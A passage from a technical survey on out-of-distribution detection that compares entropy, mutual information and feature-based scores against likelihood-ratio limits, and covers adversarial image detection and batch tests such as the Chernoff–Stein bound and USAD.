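Predictive entropy depends on p(y|x), the probabilities of the classes y for an input x, whereas the likelihood ratio depends on how often x itself occurs under P0 and P1. If a developer relabels animal photographs as indoor or outdoor and retrains the network, the entropy for each photograph may change greatly, but its likelihood ratio stays the same.

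Even perfect class probabilities can mislead the detector. Suppose a network distinguishes two equally common classes, distributed as N(−2,1) and N(2,1). The true probability of the second class at input x is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). This is 0.9997 at x = 2, the middle of that class, and even closer to 1 at x = 10, where the density is about 10¹⁴ times lower. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives a similar example, in which maximum class probability can't pick out the improbable inputs above 4 or below −4.

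Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about an input's label differs from uncertainty about its source. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may be confident about an aeroplane that happens to have a feature separating the two animals. High entropy may be appropriate for an in-distribution photograph that shows several objects, because several labels are right.

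Paplhám and colleagues compare the optimal scores for several tasks in which a detector rejects inputs. Two of these tasks concern the classifier's own mistakes. In selective prediction, the detector rejects the inputs on which the classifier's expected loss is largest. In the regret task, it rejects those on which the classifier does much worse than the best possible predictor would.

| Task | Optimal score |
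|---|---|
| OOD detection | p1(x)/p0(x) |
| Selective prediction | A(x) + E(x) |
| Regret task | E(x) |

A(x) is the loss that even the best predictor can't avoid, and E(x), the regret, is the rest of the classifier's loss. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class, A(x) is the entropy of the true class probabilities and E(x) is their KL divergence from the classifier's prediction. In one of Paplhám and colleagues' examples, an image is a cat with probability 0.9, but the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats and the unavoidable loss is 0.33, for a total of 0.62. If such images became ten times more common among unusual inputs, their likelihood ratio would rise tenfold, but none of these numbers would change.

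For a Bayesian model, which keeps a probability distribution over its possible parameters (the posterior), mutual information equals the expected regret under this loss, so it estimates the score for the regret task. It can help with OOD detection only to the extent that the classifier's regret is high where the likelihood ratio is high.

To see how far the tasks diverge, Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they could compute every optimal score exactly. The problem has one region with a rapidly oscillating target, one with very little training data, and one with a lot of noise. They used each score to reject 20% of the inputs. Selective prediction mostly rejected inputs from the noisy region, whereas OOD detection rejected inputs from the region with little training data. At most 1% of the inputs that either one rejected were rejected by both.

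They then ranked 14 uncertainty methods on real images. On CIFAR-10 photographs with about fifty human labels each, the ranking by regret correlated at only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of similar OOD images, and at 0.04 with the ranking by detection of very different ones. On a collection of face photographs, the two correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. The rankings therefore sometimes agree fairly well, but a benchmark for one task is weak evidence about performance on the other.

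Entropy also varies with the random seed used in training. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) repeated ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and used entropy to detect images of house numbers. The average AUROC was 0.884, with a standard deviation of 0.034 between seeds, and on some seeds the network confidently assigned house numbers to its animal and vehicle classes. The likelihood ratio did not change between seeds because the images were the same.

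A developer can put some information about the likelihood ratio into the class probabilities by also training on examples of OOD inputs. In outlier exposure, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these examples. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the prediction that ideal training of this kind would produce. With K classes, the maximum class probability is

π·m + (1 − π)/K,

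where π is the probability that the input is normal and m is the probability of its likeliest class if it is normal. Since π falls as the likelihood ratio rises, it is an optimal score when the examples come from P1. But m still interferes. With ten classes, an image with π = 0.5 and a clear class (m = 1) has a maximum class probability of 0.55. An image that is much more likely to be normal, with π = 0.9, but could equally well belong to either of two classes (m = 0.5) has 0.46, so the detector flags it first. A separate output for "none of the classes" avoids the problem, because its ideal value is 1 − π.

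### Scores far from the training data

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves what happens to several uncertainty scores when an input moves very far from the training data. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. The last layer of such a network outputs a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

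1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply one feature of the input by a larger and larger number. The input eventually stays in a single region, because it can't leave a convex region along a straight line and come back, and there are only finitely many regions to visit.
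3. In this last region, each logit changes at a constant rate. If none of the rates is zero, all the logits go to plus or minus infinity.
4. The softmax probabilities therefore settle at fixed values. If no two classes have the same rate, the class whose logit grows fastest ends up with a probability of 1.

If one logit grows by 0.3 per unit of distance and another by 0.1, moving 50 units further out multiplies the odds of the first class over the second by e^10, or about 22,000. As the distance keeps growing, the entropy of a single network's prediction goes to zero, so a detector that flags high entropy fails to flag the most extreme inputs.

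The theorem also covers ensembles. Each member's prediction settles at a fixed value, so predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities do too. These scores can settle at high values, so for ensembles the theorem alone doesn't establish Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion that the scores can't reliably detect OOD inputs. If each of five members becomes certain of one of two classes, the mutual information is 0 when all five agree, 0.50 when they split four to one and 0.67 when they split three to two. Detection therefore depends on whether the members disagree far from the data, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. In Ulmer and Cinà's two-dimensional experiments, an ensemble trained to have more diverse members had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty.

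The assumption that no rate is zero can fail, for example when a boundary between classes runs parallel to the feature that is growing. It failed for about 6.3% of the points in one of Ulmer and Cinà's plots. They leave open whether the result extends to GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The theorem describes a limit that photographs can't reach, because pixel values are bounded. The theorem is more relevant to data such as laboratory measurements, where a wrong unit can make a value a thousand times too large.

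### Mutual information when training data are plentiful

Li and colleagues point out that as normal data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a single set of parameters. The mutual information then goes to zero for every input, including OOD inputs, where ensemble members are supposed to disagree because training data are scarce. The total variation between P0 and P1 stays the same, so the mutual information does not measure the difference between them.

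The argument holds when the normal data completely determine the model's parameters. But a large neural network may have many parameter settings that agree on all normal inputs and disagree elsewhere, and normal data alone can't remove that disagreement. Detection can also still work as the mutual information approaches zero, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Halving the mutual information for every input, for example, changes neither the ranking nor the AUROC.

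Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a Bayesian last layer on top of a fixed network, trained to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary network. They scored inputs by the maximum class probability of the averaged prediction, so the experiment shows that the benefit of averaging over the posterior disappears, but it doesn't test how well mutual information ranks the inputs.

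### How much of the divergence trained networks keep

A network usually turns the input into features, the features into logits and the logits into probabilities, which the detector then reduces to a single score. By the data-processing inequality, each step can lose information that later steps cannot restore. Softmax, for example, gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. Reducing the probabilities to one number loses more. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes two inputs of severity grade 3 that a network misclassified as grade 0 and grade 2. Their mutual information scores were nearly the same, 0.024 and 0.027, although the uncertainty was concentrated on different classes.

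Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026), in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, estimated how much KL divergence small classifiers preserve. They estimated the divergence between each class and all the others, first for the inputs and then for the logits, and averaged it over classes. The table gives their estimates for a plain network with four hidden layers.

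| Data | KL in the inputs (bits) | KL in the logits (bits) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a yin-yang pattern, three classes | 6.3 | 4.0 | 63% |
| Noisy 8-by-8 images of a white row or column | 26.6 | 7.5 | 28% |
| Handwritten digits | 258.8 | 14.8 | 6% |

A detector can lose most of the divergence without losing much accuracy. With 14.8 bits left, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still allows the sum of the error rates to be as low as about 0.00002. The digit network trained with dropout kept about twice as much divergence (29.2 bits) as the plain one but had a higher miss rate. In a simpler test with two overlapping bell curves, a trained network came close to the best possible error rates.

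The estimates for digits are also uncertain. The method is biased for finite samples, and the bias usually grows with the number of dimensions. Different classes may share no images, which would make the true divergence infinite, so Aksoy and colleagues added a little noise to the inputs before estimating it.

Their measurements concern differences between classes, which training rewards the network for keeping. Training on normal inputs does not reward it for keeping the differences between normal and unusual inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a score based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537. This overlap also affects every score computed from the logits, because the logits are a function of the features.

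Li and colleagues estimated the best detection possible from a network's features by training a linear classifier on both normal and OOD features, though a real defender would not have the OOD features. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1 on a difficult collection of OOD images. They call this gap irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features, and part of the gap may come from normal and OOD images that overlap before the network processes them.

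A defender can also choose features for detection instead of using those learned for classification. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, transform a trained network's features to increase the KL divergence between normal and OOD inputs, while discarding variation unrelated to the difference. The best transformation depends on what they assume about the OOD distribution. One of the resulting methods ranked among the top three of 21 on every dataset and network they tested. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, which limits the best possible detector. A real detector has to learn from a finite sample, so removing irrelevant variation may bring it closer to that limit, even though the transformation can't raise the limit.

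## How close do measured detectors come to these limits?

Nobody can compute the lowest possible error rates for real photographs, because nobody knows the densities. Researchers can still estimate part of the limit from below by training a classifier on both normal and unusual inputs.

### An oracle trained on both kinds of input

Li and colleagues call such a classifier an oracle. Their main tests use networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The OOD images come from three other collections: ImageNet-OOD, which has photographs from a larger version of ImageNet in classes that don't overlap with the 1,000; iNaturalist, which has images of plants and animals; and Textures, which has images of surface patterns. For each network and collection, the oracle learns the weighted sum of the network's last hidden features that best separates normal images from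 OOD ones. Li and colleagues treat one minus the oracle's AUROC on held-out images as the error caused by indistinguishable features, which no detector working from those features could avoid.

The linear oracle's AUROC is only an estimate of the true ceiling. The oracle is itself a detector that uses the features, so apart from sampling error its AUROC can't exceed the ceiling, but it can fall well short. A weighted sum of the features is the best possible statistic when normal and OOD features follow bell curves that differ only in their means. But if normal features form one cluster and OOD features form two, on opposite sides of it, any weighted sum has an AUROC of about 0.5. Distance from the centre would separate the two kinds perfectly in that case, so a detector based on distance could beat a linear oracle.

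Paplhám and colleagues ran a similar check on a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Their unusual inputs were drawings, dolls and animals that a face-finding program had mistaken for human faces. A linear classifier trained on the network's features separated these from the normal photographs with an AUROC of 0.983. Fourteen uncertainty methods using the same features reached only 0.480 to 0.675.

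Some of that gap comes from the images' source rather than their content. The same kind of classifier could tell ordinary face photographs in the two collections apart with an AUROC of 0.936. But when both sets came from the same web collection, it still separated real faces from the drawings, dolls and animals with an AUROC of 0.956, which requires a total variation of at least 0.70 between the two sets of features. In this case the features contained most of the information a detector needed, and the uncertainty estimates did not preserve it.

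### Features that don't help

Li and colleagues used their oracle to study the errors of a common detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where normal features vary little. The oracle's own error accounts for part of the detector's error. To explain the rest, they looked for features that carry no information about whether an image is OOD but still add to the distance.

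Li and colleagues pooled the normal and OOD features, found the directions in which these varied most, and recomputed the distance with only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, one of the two types of network they tested, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. They attribute this part of the error to irrelevant features.

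An operator can't make the same correction, because choosing the directions requires OOD images. The operator also can't rely on directions chosen for other OOD images. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist images worse. Unlike the error due to indistinguishable features, this error occurs even though the features contain the needed information, because the operator doesn't know P1 and so can't tell which features matter.

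### Miss rates on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also tested scores computed from the logits, using 14 networks and the same three OOD collections. They set each threshold to flag 5% of normal images. Averaged over all networks and collections, maximum class probability missed 66.5% of the OOD images. Entropy, the largest logit and the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits) each missed more than 60%.

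Larger networks miss fewer OOD images, but they still miss many. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum class probability missed 83% of images with a small network, ResNet-18, and 56% with the largest, ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale image data. The oracle's AUROC for the large network was below 0.95. If a detector's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean missing about 25% of OOD images at the same false-alarm rate, less than half the share that maximum class probability missed.

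The errors come from both normal and out-of-distribution images. High entropy is reasonable for normal photographs of several objects, and when Li and colleagues compared only these with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. On the striped patterns in Textures, the networks were instead about as confident as on normal photographs, and every logit-based score performed at roughly chance level.

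The results for text were worse. Li and colleagues used a BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of normal sentence pairs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the four scores missed 95% to 96% of pairs from a collection based on image captions, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. They missed 83% to 88% of pairs from a collection based on questions about Wikipedia articles.

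The caption collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have been confident on it because it was right. In a benchmark for OOD detection, such an input counts as a miss, but an operator who only wants correct answers might want the detector to pass it.

### Attempts to close the gap

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give uncertain predictions on example OOD inputs, improves detection of some inputs but harms performance on others. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with photographs from Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. Detection improved for most of the OOD datasets they tested, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network's accuracy also fell by more than 10% on images that had changed in style or quality but still belonged to its classes.

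A separate output for "none of the classes" is optimal in theory if its training examples come from P1. Li and colleagues tested a case where they don't, training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Combining scores could help, because distances and logits might fail on different inputs. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the maximum class probability, after putting them on a common scale, improved detection of Textures images for some networks. Neither this sum nor a more elaborate combination from earlier research brought a clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

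Scale helps more reliably. Across 54 networks, the AUROC of maximum class probability rose almost in line with accuracy on ImageNet until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, but ImageNet-OOD is drawn from that version, so these networks had already trained on the classes it treats as unfamiliar. The jump shows how much examples from P1 help, but it isn't evidence that the networks would detect classes absent from their training data.

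### Fourteen methods compared

The results on CIFAR-10 are much better. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods, using each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty as the score. CIFAR-100 was the OOD dataset closest to the training data. For distant OOD inputs, they averaged results over images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. They also measured how well each score ranked normal images by regret, the part of the classifier's loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. The table shows six of the methods, with ranks out of 14 in brackets.

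| Method | Basis of the score | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, distant OOD | Rank for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement among five networks | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 8 |
| DDU | Density of the features under normal data | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | Disagreement among sampled last layers | 0.872 (4) | 0.907 (3) | 7 |
| Evidential network | A predicted distribution over class probabilities | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 1 |
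| SWAG | Disagreement among networks sampled near the end of training | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 2 |
| NatPN | A predicted distribution that depends on feature density | 0.256 (14) | 0.219 (14) | 14 |

The deep ensemble was the best detector of CIFAR-100 images. Li and colleagues base their case against epistemic uncertainty on an experiment with a Bayesian last layer. The same type of layer did worse here than the ensemble, so their experiment may understate what separately trained networks can do. DDU's success on distant images isn't evidence that class probabilities detect them well, because DDU's score is a density in feature space.

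SWAG's rank changed most clearly between the tasks, from second for regret to eleventh for CIFAR-100. The evidential network's first place for regret is less secure. Paplhám and colleagues measured regret with the logarithmic loss, and when they switched to the Brier loss, which squares the errors in the class probabilities, the evidential network fell to thirteenth and SWAG rose to first. The evidential network also had the largest regret of all 14 methods. It still ranked first under the logarithmic loss because the ranking is based on how well a score orders the classifier's regrets, regardless of their size.

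NatPN's scores mostly ranked inputs in the wrong order. Reversing them would have given AUROCs of 0.744 and 0.781, still lower than those of the other methods.

If the scores for in-distribution and OOD images follow bell curves of equal width, the best AUROC in the table, 0.935, corresponds to missing about 31% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Paplhám and colleagues used only epistemic estimates, so their benchmark doesn't show whether other scores from the same networks would have done better. Schweighofer and colleagues made that comparison with ensembles of ten networks on 16 pairs of normal and OOD image datasets. Predictive entropy was among the best scores overall, and an epistemic score came first on only one pair. They suggest this may be because the images contain little noise. If few normal images are ambiguous, predictive entropy raises few false alarms on them, and removing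 the aleatoric part helps little.

Schweighofer and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images with effects such as noise and blur. With separately trained networks, epistemic scores detected moderately corrupted images best, but the different kinds of score performed about equally well at the highest severity. With a last-layer Laplace approximation, predictive and expected entropy beat the epistemic scores at every severity.

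### Adversarial inputs

Smith and Gal hypothesized that adversarial images lie away from the set of natural images, in regions where the training data do not determine the network's answer, so mutual information should be high there. They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, using a network with dropout in its final layers and 20 predictions per image.

They compared three attacks. The simplest one changes the image in a single step, in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The other two take many small steps, and one of these uses momentum, so its earlier steps influence later ones. The table gives the AUROCs at the smaller of two limits on the change to each pixel. The reversed entropy column is one minus the AUROC for predictive entropy.

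| Attack | Attacks that changed the label | Predictive entropy | Reversed entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 56% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Many steps | 90% | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Many steps with momentum | 92% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful. It ranked adversarial images above normal ones more often than not, as the hypothesis predicts, but its AUROC of 0.73 is modest. Flagging low entropy would have worked far better against the two stronger attacks, because they produced unusually confident predictions, while the predictions for many normal images were uncertain. The normal set also included photographs with added random noise, which may explain some of that uncertainty.

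Smith and Gal also found holes in the dropout network's uncertainty. They searched through images from a digit generator and found a shape that resembled no digit but that the network confidently classified as a 2. Combining several dropout networks removed some of these holes. Smith and Gal suggested that attackers could exploit the remaining ones.

Schweighofer and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with ensembles and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They attacked one network, kept the images that it classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards, and compared these with the originals. Their results varied with the attack they used.

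After a one-step attack, the entropy of the predictions rose. The ensemble's predictive entropy and expected entropy detected the altered images best, and epistemic scores did worse, as they had on OOD images. After a many-step attack, the attacked network was more confident than on the original images, but the entropy of the ensemble's mean prediction rose slightly. Epistemic scores now detected the altered images best, and the attacked network's own entropy did worse than guessing.

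This is probably because the attacker targeted only one network. If that network is confidently wrong and others still give the original answer, the ensemble's members disagree. Schweighofer and colleagues expect similar results for attacks on the whole ensemble, because adversarial images often fool several similar networks. Smith and Gal's results give some reason to doubt this, since their attacks on the dropout network left predictive entropy far lower for adversarial images than for normal ones.

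Schweighofer and colleagues then reversed the test for the many-step attack and flagged inputs with low uncertainty. The attacked network's own entropy went from one of the worst scores to the best. They don't present this as a defence, because it relies on knowing that the attack produces very confident predictions, and an attacker could limit the change in entropy. Kalita and Singh's networks were also more confident about strongly attacked images than about normal ones.

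### Catching the network's own mistakes

The case for uncertainty scores is stronger when the aim is to avoid wrong answers. Schweighofer and colleagues let an ensemble answer only the normal test images on which it was most certain, varying the share of images from 50% to 100%. Its average accuracy over these shares was 90.2% with images selected by predictive entropy and 83.0% with images selected at random. Mutual information did about as well as entropy, at 90.1%.

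On medical images, how well a score detects unusual inputs can differ greatly from how well it detects mistakes. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They used images with rulers or annotations as the OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROCs for one of their two network types. The columns for mistakes measure how well each score separated wrong diagnoses from right ones across normal and OOD images combined.

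| Score | Skin: rulers | Skin: mistakes | Ultrasound: annotations | Ultrasound: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Mutual information from dropout | 0.495 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.667 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

The uncertainty scores were close to chance at finding rulers and annotations. They were better than the distance at finding wrong diagnoses, though only slightly for skin images. The distance had some advantage in finding rulers and annotations because Anthony and Kamnitsas computed it from an early layer, which they chose because earlier research had found such artefacts easiest to detect there.

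To see how the artefacts affected the diagnoses, the researchers covered the artefact in each of 478 images with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and ran the network again. Some artefacts had made the network more confident. Some diagnoses were right only while the artefact was present, and these made up a larger share of the OOD predictions that maximum class probability did not flag than of all OOD predictions. A test that counts mistakes scores these diagnoses as successes, although they could fail in a hospital where rulers are associated with different diseases.

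Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both kinds of score, first rejecting images with unusual features and then uncertain predictions. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer of them depended on artefacts, but the two filters together rejected more images than either did alone.

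## How much does it help to test many inputs together?

The limits so far apply to a detector that judges each input separately. An operator may instead have many inputs from one source, such as requests from a single account, and want to know whether the source is normal. The limits then depend on the distributions of whole batches, which are easier to tell apart than those of single inputs.

For the two bell curves, N(0,1) and N(2,1), the best test of a batch uses the average score of its n inputs. Averaging leaves the means 2 apart but divides the standard deviation by √n, so the means are 2√n standard deviations apart. With four inputs, the total variation rises from 0.683 to 0.954. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test misses 0.9% of unusual batches of four, compared with 36.1% of unusual single inputs.

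The same happens for any two distributions that differ at all, provided the inputs are independent. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out that the total variation between batches approaches 1 as the batch grows, and that it never falls because a test can always ignore the extra inputs. For example, a long series of posts from a social media account can show whether a program wrote them, even though one post may not.

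### How fast the errors fall

Suppose that all n inputs come independently from P0 or all come independently from P1. The Chernoff–Stein lemma gives the lowest possible miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate:

miss rate ≈ e^(−n·D), where D = KL(P0 ‖ P1).

More exactly, −(1/n) times the logarithm of the lowest miss rate approaches D, which is called the exponent. The argument has four steps:

1. The log-ratio log(p0/p1) of a batch is the sum of the log-ratios of its inputs. By the law of large numbers, it is close to n·D for nearly all normal batches.
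2. These typical batches are therefore about e^(−n·D) times as probable under P1 as under P0.
3. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate must pass 95% of normal batches, including most of the typical ones. Under P1, the typical batches that it passes have a total probability of about e^(−n·D), and all of them are misses.
4. A detector that passes only typical batches misses no more than that, so the rate is achievable.

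The false-alarm rate affects the miss rate for a given n but not the exponent. The order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters. Aksoy and colleagues give KL(P1 ‖ P0) for this case, but that is the exponent for false alarms at a fixed miss rate. It is infinite in the earlier four-cell example because normal inputs never fall in cell d. A detector that flags every batch containing an input from d never raises a false alarm, but it misses abnormal batches that contain none.

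*On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case* (2023) describes the lemma as suited to problems in which the two errors have very different costs. When both matter, the defender can minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, as in *Applications of Information Theory* (2016). The best exponent is then the Chernoff information:

C = −log of the smallest value of ∫ p0^α · p1^(1−α), over α from 0 to 1.

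At α = ½ the integral is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, and *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011) treats the integral as a measure of how much the densities overlap. C is never larger than either KL divergence, because the test now has to reduce both errors at once. For the bell curves, C is 0.5 nats and the KL divergence is 2 nats.

Testing one batch after another at a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about one normal batch in twenty. A sequential test avoids this by monitoring the stream continuously and limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. But *The Type-II Error of Test Supermartingales* (2026) proves that it can't beat the Chernoff–Stein exponent. Stopping the sequential test after t inputs gives an ordinary test of t inputs with a false-alarm rate no higher than that limit, so the Chernoff–Stein lemma applies to it.

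### How many inputs are enough

In the four-cell example, the total variation was 0.7 for a detector given the cell and 0.1 for one given only whether the entropy is high or low. Setting e^(−n·D) or e^(−n·C) equal to 1% gives a rough batch size for each detector.

| | Test sees the cell | Test sees only high or low entropy |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P0 ‖ P1), in nats | 1.39 | 0.0216 |
| Inputs for a 1% miss rate | about 4 | about 213 |
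| Chernoff information, in nats | 0.70 | 0.0055 |
| Inputs for a combined error of 1% | about 7 | about 830 |

A batch can therefore make up for a poor score, but here it takes more than fifty times as many inputs.

These figures use only the exponent, so they can be far off for a finite batch. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test that uses the cells misses 1.1% of unusual four-input batches, so the estimate for that test is good. For the entropy test, the normal approximation gives about 360 inputs rather than 213.

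Chakraborty and colleagues give a guarantee that requires only the total variation:

1. Let A be the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions. It has probability p under P0 and p + TV under P1.
2. Count how many of the n inputs fall in A, and flag the batch if the share exceeds p + TV/2.
3. An error requires the share to be off by at least TV/2. By a standard bound on such deviations, each of the two error rates is at most e^(−n·TV²/2).
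4. The total variation between batches is therefore at least 1 − 2e^(−n·TV²/2).

The number of inputs needed is thus at most a constant divided by TV². For a combined error of 1%, the constant is about 10.6, so the test that uses the cells needs at most 22 inputs and the entropy test at most 1,060. Some pairs of distributions need far fewer. For example, if 10% of unusual inputs are of a kind that P0 never produces and the rest look normal, TV is also 0.1, but a batch of 44 unusual inputs has a 99% chance of including at least one of that kind.

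Chakraborty and colleagues convert this result to an AUROC by assuming that the best detector reaches the upper bound on AUROC, which it may not. Using the minimum given earlier, (1 + TV)/2, is safer and gives an AUROC of at least 1 − e^(−n·TV²/2) for the best batch test.

In one of their experiments, a simple classifier distinguished human from machine-written text with an AUROC of 0.73 given one text and 0.97 given two from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. Part of the gain probably had another cause, perhaps the way they built the training pairs.

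Testing more inputs together helps only if the test combines them sensibly. In the four-cell example, 30% of normal inputs and 40% of unusual ones have high entropy. A detector that flags a batch when most of its inputs have high entropy will miss nearly every large unusual batch, because only about 40% of the inputs in such a batch have high entropy. The cut-off should lie between 30% and 40%. Aksoy and colleagues took a majority vote over a small network's classifications of several inputs from the same class. The vote reduced errors once the network had trained for long enough, but they note that adding votes can also increase errors.

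*Large Deviation Analysis of Score-based Hypothesis Testing* (Diao, Banerjee and Tarokh, 2024) studies a test that averages a statistic other than the log-likelihood ratio over the batch. Both error rates fall exponentially as the batch grows if the threshold lies strictly between the statistic's means under the two distributions. If the means are equal, no such threshold exists. In the earlier example, where half of the unusual inputs have low entropy and half have high entropy, averaging entropy would therefore not help if the unusual inputs have the same mean entropy as normal inputs.

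### When only part of the batch is unusual

Attacks often arrive mixed with normal traffic. Suppose that each input in a suspicious batch is unusual with probability η and normal otherwise. The likelihood ratio of an input is then 1 + η(L − 1), where L is the ratio for a fully unusual source. If every kind of unusual input can also occur under P0, L averages 1 over normal inputs, so the terms proportional to η cancel and

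D ≈ ½η² × the average of (L − 1)² over normal inputs.

Halving the share of unusual inputs therefore makes the required batch about four times as large. For the entropy test at η = 10%, the exponent drops from 0.0216 to 0.000235, and reaching a 1% miss rate takes nearly 20,000 inputs.

The test that uses the cells loses much less. Its exponent drops to 0.055, so about 84 inputs are enough. The η² rule does not apply here because P0 never produces an input in d, so a single such input proves that the batch is not entirely normal. In a mixed batch, 5% of inputs fall in d, and the exponent shrinks roughly in proportion to η. A score that merges d with a common kind of normal input does even more harm when attacks are rare.

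### A test of feature spread and stability

USAD, the test that Zhou and colleagues introduced in June 2026, compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of normal ones. It uses the classifier's last hidden features rather than its class probabilities, so it can use information that entropy discards. It combines two statistics:

- Variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the spread of the batch's features and the spread of the reference set's features. Attacks can push images away from where normal ones lie and so make the features more or less spread out.
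- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures stability. The test adds small random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the batch and the reference set. Attacked images often lie near a boundary between classes, where their features should be less stable.

USAD sets its threshold with a permutation test. It pools the batch with the reference set, splits the pool at random 100 times and recomputes the combined statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if at most four of the random splits score at least as high as the real one. If all the images are normal and independent, the real split is no more likely to rank near the top than any other, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5/101, just under 5%. This bound holds for any batch size and doesn't require knowing the densities.

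Zhou and colleagues first tested batches made up entirely of adversarial images. When a many-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network changed each pixel by up to 4/255, USAD caught essentially every batch of 10. An earlier test that compares average features caught 29% of batches of 10 and 83% of batches of 50. Weaker attacks were harder to detect. The table gives USAD's detection rate for batches of 50.

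| Largest change per pixel | CIFAR-10, many-step attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (a standard combination of attacks) | ImageNet, many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66% | 30% | 22% |
| 2/255 | 93% | 100% | 81% |
| 3/255 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The figures for weak attacks depend on the setup. In another run with the many-step attack on CIFAR-10 and a reference set of 100 images, the rates were 80% at 1/255 and 78% at 2/255.

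Mixing in normal images made detection harder. With perturbations of 4/255, USAD caught 90% of batches of 50 when 40% of the images were adversarial, and 35% when 20% were. At 20%, USAD's combination of statistics did worse than variance discrepancy alone, which caught 78% of batches. Adding a third statistic, the difference between average features, also reduced the detection rate for the weakest attacks.

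Larger batches helped up to a point. The next table shows how often USAD raised an alarm at 8/255 with a fixed reference set of 100 images.

| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

When one image in a batch of 50 is adversarial (2%), the alarm rate is no higher than the permitted false-alarm rate.

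Zhou and colleagues explain the levelling-off with an informal bound, in which the miss rate falls roughly as e^(−c·N·η²). The constant c depends on how strongly the attack changes the statistic, and N is the effective sample size, r·m/(r + m) for r reference images and m images in the batch. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises N only from 33 to 91, and no batch can raise it above 100. An operator could also enlarge the reference set, since normal images are usually easy to collect.

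The test has other limits:

- It needs access to the network's internal features.
- It can miss a change that affects neither the spread nor the stability of the features.
- It detects any difference in these properties, including harmless ones. On a newer collection of photographs of the same ten CIFAR-10 classes, the two statistics separately flagged 8% and 10% of normal batches. With thresholds raised to flag only 1% of these, each still caught more than 99% of fully adversarial batches at 4/255.
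- An attacker who designs a whole batch to pass the test can lower its detection rate.

### Finding the unusual inputs

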